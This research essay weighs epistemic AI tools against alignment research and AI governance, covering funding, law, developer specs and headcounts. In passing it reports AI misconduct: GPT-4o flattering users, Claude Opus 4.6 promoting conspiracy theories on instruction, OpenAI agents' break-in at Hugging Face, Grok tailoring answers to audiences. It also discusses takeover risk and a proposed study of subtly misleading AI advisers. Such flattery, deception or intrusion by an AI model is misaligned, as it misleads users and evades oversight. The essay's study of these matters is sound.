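Since computing power is likely to become a bottleneck as AI automates research, Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* recommends winning over the people who allocate it, mainly the leaders of AI companies and governments. If a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing set aside 0.1% of it for epistemic tools, they would get $10 million, 200 times the prize money in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament.

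The 1930 model is a small example of outside support leading to a tool that advocates want. Levine and colleagues thank Anthropic and Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, for support with funding and computing. Training took roughly 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations (six per parameter for each word fragment), about a thousandth of common estimates for GPT-4, a 2023 model. But Levine and colleagues also hope to learn how language models generalise, which is reason enough for an AI company to be interested.

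Outsiders can rarely check such allocations, because companies seldom publish how they divide their computing power. A company that promised 0.1% of its computing power to better forecasting could use it for its own forecasts. Finnveden suggests starting epistemic projects inside AI companies, so that they continue even if outside teams can no longer compete. That would help the companies make better decisions, but it would widen the gap between them and everyone else.

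### Developers' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document about how their models should behave. Changing a few lines of such a document and training models to follow them can affect more conversations than a separate tool is ever likely to reach.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions from the company, from businesses that build on its models and from users. Nobody can override a small set of safety rules, but most other rules are defaults. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can change. OpenAI also promises never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose, and to design answers to benefit users rather than to increase revenue or time spent in the app.

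Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how Claude should act and why. It asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks with so many people at once. The constitution accepts reliance that users would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming.

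| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Users' independent thinking | Help users make their own best decisions, and do not steer them with an agenda | Protect users' ability to reason for themselves, and avoid encouraging unhealthy reliance |
| Changing a user's mind | Be objective by default and avoid flattery | Use only legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. Influence that Claude would not want to disclose is a warning sign |
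| Writing persuasion for someone else | Allow general political persuasion, but not manipulation targeted at particular people or groups | A persuasive essay is not a lie by Claude, so what matters is the harm it could do |
| Instructions from businesses | They can change many defaults, within the safety rules | They can change many defaults, but cannot turn Claude against the users it is talking to |

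The councillor's debating partner would be acceptable under both documents. The canvasser is a harder case, especially if it argues for one side without tailoring its message to anyone.

OpenAI reports that, in its tests of compliance with the Spec, GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Some of the improvement reflects changes to the Spec after OpenAI had trained the older models. The tests use a small number of examples to cover a long document, and OpenAI is evaluating its own models.

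Models can still depart far from the rules written for them. In February 2025, OpenAI revised the Spec so that models would act like "a firm sounding board", as The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* reported. Two months later it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. The rule did not prevent the mistake, but it made it hard for OpenAI to defend the flattery as intended. Claude Opus 4.6 came out after the constitution, yet it nearly always promoted conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues instructed it to, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against turning Claude against its users.

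Companies also have to decide whose idea of fairness to follow. OpenAI compared the public's preferences among answers with a model's rankings based on the Spec, and people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These include some of the subjects where a truth-tracking assistant would matter most. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes, but it alone decides which ones to adopt.

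### Law

Legislators can make some of these rules compulsory. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if the system meets all of these conditions:

- It materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
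- It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies even if the company did not intend the distortion. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A chatbot that frightened elderly people into signing over their savings would probably meet every condition, but the canvasser probably would not. Models in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues moved opinions by about ten points, mostly with accurate claims, and a regulator would struggle to show that this impaired anyone's ability to decide or that a changed vote was a significant harm. A flattering assistant is somewhere in between. The ban also does little about a tool that slowly distorts what people believe without pushing them towards any particular decision.

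The ban's effect is hard to judge. A company that drops a manipulative feature before launch leaves no public trace, and the companies most likely to comply may never have planned one. Regulators could learn more by asking companies which designs their lawyers have rejected.

In 2024, Finnveden proposed a narrower rule that AI systems should not systematically tell different audiences contradictory things. A regulator could check this with scripted users, as Timoneda did in finding that Grok answered climate sceptics differently from people with no stated view. Finnveden was more cautious about banning blatant falsehoods. He thought a ban might work with fair judges and a high threshold, but that a government could otherwise use it to push its own agenda.

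### Purchases, prizes and grants

Governments and foundations can also pay for tools that users will not buy. Suppose ten ministries each promise $200,000 a year to any forecasting service that beats their own analysts on 200 settled questions. A developer whose service beat the analysts at all ten would earn $2 million a year, and the ministries would pay nothing if no service succeeded. This works only where someone can check the answers, so it suits economic forecasts much better than moral advice.

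Prizes also reward results. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* suggests that a prize for better benchmarks might achieve more than collecting data directly, since a good benchmark leads other people to collect data and build tools. Contests can draw many builders. Metaculus' tournaments attracted 173 bots in spring 2026 and 274 that summer. But the prize money was small, and many builders may have entered for the publicity or to test systems they planned to trade with.

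Grants suit work that is hard to score in advance, such as the 1930 model. But a foundation has to decide whether to back a team before seeing results, and may learn years later that it chose badly.

Public buyers can also make AI tools less truthful. When President Trump barred federal agencies from buying models that failed a test of "ideological neutrality", he used the same purchasing power that could reward accuracy. If officials can reject a tool because they dislike its answers, developers have a reason to supply answers officials will like. Ministries could reduce this risk by publishing their test questions after each purchase and letting an outside body mark the answers. Finnveden would go further and have a non-partisan agency use AI to inform government decisions, or openly review how other agencies use it.

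### Open records and outside evaluators

People need a way to tell which tools deserve their trust. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes a system in which each piece of content would carry a secure record of who made it, with which model and on whose authority. When one agent asked another for information, both would log the question, the sources and how they weighed them. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine the logs. Libraries and universities would keep protected collections of facts that people had checked, as a reference for everyone.

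Most of this does not exist yet. Detailed records of who wrote what could also help a government watch its critics. The third agent could be wrong too, so people would still have to inspect some of its decisions. Few users will read the logs, so the benefit depends on journalists, researchers or rival companies reading them.

Independent evaluation is more developed. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money should test epistemic tools instead of building them, since this may cost less and gives larger companies a reason to do better. Finnveden wants evaluators with different political affiliations, so each side has one it trusts. Anyone can rerun the forecasting work of Chandak and colleagues, because they released their data, code and models.

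Outside evaluators have already changed some minds. For example, METR's report on Anthropic helped persuade Lifland and colleagues to revise their forecasts. But METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation, which a company with something to hide could refuse. Evaluators who rely on public access can work without permission, though they learn less and may lose their evidence when a company withdraws a model.

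### Which obstacle each lever removes

A lack of demand, data, ground truth or trust can hold a tool back. More of the levers address data and trust than demand or ground truth. Generated questions, dated models and most forecasting benchmarks get their ground truth from events, but philosophy has no such events to check answers against. Trained judges could grade some conceptual work, but their mistakes would be built into the tools. The entries below are judgments based on the cases above, and a dash means the lever does little about the obstacle.

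| Lever | Missing demand | Missing data | Missing ground truth | Missing trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated questions | – | Supplies thousands of settled questions | For short-term forecasts | – |
| Models with a historical cutoff | – | Makes past events usable for tests | For long-range forecasts, if nothing leaks | – |
| Public tests | Give developers a target | Provide some practice material | Where events or experts can settle the answer | Show which tools do well |
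| Demonstrations | Show buyers what is possible | – | – | Help, if run on the buyer's own questions |
| Computing power | – | Pays for generating it | – | – |
| Developers' rules | – | – | – | Help, if outsiders can test compliance |
| Law | – | – | – | Deters the worst manipulation |
| Purchases, prizes and grants | Pay for what users will not | Can pay for collecting it | – | Help, if an outside body marks the results |
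| Open records and outside evaluators | – | Let others reuse it | – | Let critics check a tool's claims |

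## Epistemic AI compared with alignment research and AI governance

Even if a funder knows how to speed up a good forecasting tool, the same money and people might do more good elsewhere. Many people who work on existential risk would prioritize alignment research or AI governance, which covers laws, company rules and agreements between states.

People who prioritize alignment research see misaligned AI as a more direct danger than poor reasoning. Suppose every minister and chief executive knew the exact chance that the next model would escape human control. They could decide not to build it, but they would be no closer to building a safe one. Good alignment methods would help even if people built the model for bad reasons.

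Rules can also influence people whom information does not. A company that knows the risk may keep racing because its rivals will, and a law that binds them all removes that reason. Some campaigners add that without legislation, companies can ignore any advance in safety research.

Another argument is that safety researchers are unusually well suited to teaching AI systems to do safety research. The commenter on Forethought's 2025 article who wanted only about 5% of people on protective applications pointed out that these researchers wrote much of the material a system would need to learn from, including the notes and rough drafts behind finished papers. They also have the judgment to grade its output, while building an app can be left to a contractor.

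This isn't a strong case for moving many people now. The commenter thought collecting the drafts would take little time, since most organisations already keep old documents and only have to agree to share them. Grading may take longer, judging by the hours researchers spent on ratings for TASTE.

### How far apart the recommendations are

Forethought thinks perhaps 30% of people in the existential risk field should focus on protective AI applications now, and that it could easily make sense for more than half to do so once these applications matter a great deal. It argues that people working on these applications can steer an amount of AI labour far greater than what they could ever contribute themselves by doing technical work directly. It adds that many people can contribute in parallel, without the "jostling for position" around a few levers that it associates with political work.

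80,000 Hours would like a few hundred thoughtful, entrepreneurial people to work on AI for better decisions. It rates the area "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities, because the field is immature, job openings are few, and some projects will achieve little or do harm. It notes that Forethought's researchers are more optimistic and says it may be underrating the area.

The numbers differ less than they appear to. The table converts them into headcounts, based on an estimate that about 1,100 people worked for AI safety organisations in 2025.

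| Source | Recommendation | What it covers | People, out of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, now | About 30% | All protective applications, including automated alignment research | 330 |
| Forethought, later | More than half | The same | More than 550 |
| 80,000 Hours | A few hundred people | Epistemic and coordination tools | A few hundred |
| The commenter | About 5% | Protective applications, mainly automated safety research | 55 |

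If Forethought's 330 people split evenly among its three groups of applications, 220 would work on epistemic and coordination tools, the two groups that 80,000 Hours has in mind. The existential risk field also includes people working on pandemics and nuclear war, so 30% of it would be more than 330. Even so, the two organisations disagree less about how many people should start now than about how confident to be that many more should join later.

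The commenter disagrees more sharply, but part of the disagreement is about what the people should do. Automated safety research counts towards Forethought's 30%, so a funder could accept that figure and still spend almost nothing on epistemic tools.

### Counting people and money

The figure of 1,100 comes from a post on a discussion forum in September 2025. Its author estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The author used an AI research tool to help find organisations, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites.

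Readers found errors in both directions. The list leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without using the label. It also counts 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, though a member of the centre thought only about a quarter of them did relevant work. The author's earlier model predicted 484 technical staff by 2025, and the new list has 620, so the method has tended to undercount.

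Counts of safety staff inside frontier developers are even rougher. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026), Olson guessed that the people making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

The best recent funding figures come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of grant-makers from mid-2026. Its rows add up to about $0.55 billion in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million and $1 billion. Many entries are guesses. For example, the 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy is double the increase in the adviser's total over the first half of the year. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another, and the table does not separate technical research from governance.

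*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses a stricter definition and starts from $0.22 billion in 2025. In its scenario model, funding reaches only $0.41 billion in 2027, less than a quarter of what the bulletin expects for 2026. Most of that gap probably comes from what each counts as AI safety, so a claim that some area receives "1% of safety funding" means little without a definition.

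Epistemic AI has no comparable count, but the public grants are small. *Request for proposals AI for forecasting and sound reasoning* offered $100,000 to $1 million per project and stayed open until at least January 2026. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks in 2025. According to a reply on Forethought's newsletter, several of the fellows' projects continued, some with the foundation's support, but the organisers had not decided whether to run more fellowships.

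Twenty grants of the largest size would total $20 million. One technical safety non-profit raised more than that in a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. But these figures exclude for-profit companies that build forecasting systems and research assistants.

### When money is less scarce than people

Funding may soon change greatly. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That projection covers all causes, so safety would get only part of the money.

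In Chuzeville's central scenario, the money available for AI safety jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well. In this scenario, the field doesn't catch up until 2033, and about $20 billion accumulates in the meantime. He stresses that this is not a forecast. The result depends on two events that could easily both fail to happen, since both companies' valuations rest on the same enthusiasm for AI.

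If money does become plentiful, the objection that epistemic AI takes resources from better causes will apply mostly to people. Alignment research loses out when an experienced researcher switches to epistemic AI, but not when a forecasting project hires a product manager who would never have done alignment research. 80,000 Hours says such projects need product managers, designers and operations staff.

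New money would also bring a conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly depends on the value of the companies being examined. A charity that builds a tool for judging whether those companies should slow down would have the same problem, and users would have good reason to ask who paid for the tool.

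### Alignment, governance and epistemic AI side by side

The table compares the three kinds of work. The entries are judgments, based mainly on the experiments and cases in earlier sections.

| | Alignment research | AI governance | Epistemic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Addresses AI takeover directly | Could limit takeover, misuse and racing | Could improve decisions about all of these, if people act on what they learn |
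| Tractability | Good for faults that a benchmark can score, poor for choosing research directions | Depends on a few governments and companies | Good for short-term forecasts and fact-checks, poor for philosophy |
| Neglectedness | About 600 people in 2025 | About 500 people in 2025 | Few charitable projects, many commercial ones |
| Speed of feedback | Hours on small models, but unknown for far stronger systems | Years, and often unclear even then | Days for some forecasts, never for some conceptual questions |
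| Chance of harm | May strengthen models, or make an unsafe one look safe | Officials may use rules for their own ends | May favour one side, or mislead users unnoticed |
| Need for others' consent | None to start, a developer's to apply the result | Almost always | None to build, users' to have any effect |

Epistemic AI's clearest advantage is that a team can start building tools without permission, whereas slowing AI requires agreement from officials or companies. 80,000 Hours sees no conflict between the two, since both can happen at once.

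The advantage shrinks once the tool exists, because a forecasting service helps a ministry only if the ministry agrees to use it, and a context note reaches most readers only if a platform displays it. Alignment research has a similar limit. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers could reduce faults in small open models without anyone's consent, but a frontier developer has to choose to use the methods on its own models.

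Acting alone can also be a weakness. Suppose ten groups consider building a tool that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them builds it is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If most of the ten had to agree first, the chance would be well under 0.1%. But the same rule would block a good tool that most of them wrongly distrusted, so it makes more sense for tools that could do lasting damage than for a browser extension that checks citations. The need for consent makes governance slow, but it also gives people more chances to catch a mistake.

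### Work that serves both alignment and reasoning

In his 2024 analysis for Forethought, Finnveden recommends several projects that could be funded as either alignment research or epistemic AI. One is scalable oversight. Suppose a minister's staff use it to check some of the claims behind an AI adviser's view that a treaty will hold. The work is alignment research if a developer uses the staff's verdicts to train the adviser, and epistemic AI if the minister uses them to decide how far to trust the advice.

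Weak-to-strong generalisation is an approach from OpenAI in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, some of them wrong, and test whether it copies the mistakes or does better than the weaker model. The weaker model stands in for people, who will one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do.

The Alignment Research Center works on a related problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check its answers and so can't reward honesty directly.

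Finnveden argues for this work by comparing the knowledge that developers can put to use with the knowledge that AI systems could use for goals of their own. If the systems can draw on more knowledge than developers can, they may have powers that people lack and take people by surprise, which makes a takeover more likely. Even without a takeover, people would get the full benefit of AI only for goals that are easy to measure. For example, a company can easily measure whether a model persuaded a customer, but not whether it persuaded the customer of something true.

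He also proposes an experiment that would help both fields. One team would make AI advisers as accurate as possible on questions that will be resolved within a year. A second team would make them as subtly misleading as it could, and the researchers would test whether people taking the advice noticed. If they did not, developers should assume that an AI system with hidden aims could also deceive people about longer-term forecasts.

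Experiments on how people respond to AI advice are more urgent than they look because they have to wait for real events to unfold. Past-casting can test an AI system's methods at any time, but it can't test how people respond, because they already know what happened.

Only part of epistemic AI overlaps with alignment research. Reliability records for politicians and context notes on social media add almost nothing to alignment. A funder who already supports scalable oversight may have paid for much of what epistemic AI offers alignment, and should therefore judge the remaining tools by their effect on public debate and government.

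### What governance needs to know

Good rules depend on facts that legislators often lack. Epistemic AI would be part of governance if, for example, a trustworthy tool shortened reviews like METR's and so made Amodei's proposed waiting period more useful.

Strategic thinking appears to have become a smaller part of the safety field. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces how the field's research directions developed and finds that work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events between 2005 and 2013 to 6% between 2024 and 2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. Because the field has grown so much, the total amount of strategic work could still have increased. But the field now seems to put most of its effort into questions that experiments can answer, and AI that reasons well about strategy could help with the others.

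If people already accept the risks and lack only a rule that makes it safe to slow down, an extra lobbyist or treaty lawyer may achieve more than an extra forecasting engineer. But a trusted forecast could help more than another campaign if officials sincerely disagree about whether a rival would cheat.

### Societal resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object to putting alignment first for a different reason. They take AI's potential seriously and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what it can do. Two of them made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet.

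They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, neither a single company's alignment work nor attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands can protect everyone. They favour a broad set of defences that includes alignment. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part today.

In medicine, for example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the useful work starts with asking how to make trials faster without making them less safe. The same approach to forecasting would mean studying why ministries ignore forecasts before building a better forecasting system.

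This partly supports advocates of epistemic AI, since helping people judge information is a plausible part of resilience. But Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI to forecast political events little better than trained people do, so they would presumably choose different tools. They also doubt that AI can do open-ended research yet. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. If research stays that hard to automate, the critical period is further off and institutions have longer to adapt.

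The claim that resilience is neglected needs qualifying, because a lot of money is now described as resilience funding. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a separate commitment to help operators of essential services defend themselves against AI-driven attacks.

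However, the *AI safety funder bulletin* says the OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. At that rate, its $25 billion commitment would last 25 years. The foundation lists AI resilience as one of three initial programmes, which also include life sciences. The bulletin gives the resilience team's priorities as biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. None of these priorities is to help adults or governments reason better. AI resilience as a whole is therefore less neglected than it was, but the part that epistemic AI would supply may still be neglected.

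### One allocation under two sets of assumptions

A funder who has to choose needs some way to weigh these points together. Suppose the funder can hire 100 people and wants to put them all in one area. A common assumption is that each doubling of a field's workforce is worth about the same, so that a new person achieves more in a small field than in a large one. The reduction in risk is then

V = d × log₂((N + 100) / N)

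N is the number of people already in the field, and d is the value of doubling that number. Suppose that doubling any of the three fields lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. The numbers for alignment and governance come from the forum estimate, and both numbers for epistemic AI are invented.

| Field | People already working (N) | Doublings from 100 more people | Fall in risk, in percentage points |
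|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 600 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| AI governance | 500 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Epistemic AI, if companies' work does not count | 50 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Epistemic AI, if companies' work counts | 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Epistemic AI ranks first if commercial builders are not already doing the same job, and last if they are. This assumption affects the ranking much more than the value of a doubling does. If companies' work does not count, epistemic AI still ranks first when doubling it is worth only a fifth as much as doubling the other fields. If companies' work does count, doubling epistemic AI would have to be worth almost four times as much as doubling governance for it to rank above governance.

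The fall of 0.79 points is surely too large, because the assumption about doublings fits established fields better than new ones, where the first 150 people may spend years finding out what works. Anyone who expects the critical period within a year or two should also lower d for work that takes a long time to have an effect, which includes much of governance and training ministries to use new tools. But these corrections would have to be very large to matter as much as the difference between 50 people and 2,000.

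The answer also varies by tool. Companies already compete to forecast share prices and elections, so another bot that forecasts them belongs in the bottom row. Few companies work on conditional forecasts of AI policy or test whether people notice misleading advice, so those projects belong closer to the row above.

Ethical reasoning has the fewest people working on it, but without ground truth a funder cannot be sure that d is positive. If more work on such tools does harm, each added person does more harm in a neglected field. With d at −0.1, adding 100 people to a field of 50 raises the risk by 0.16 points, while adding them to a field of 2,000 would hardly change it.
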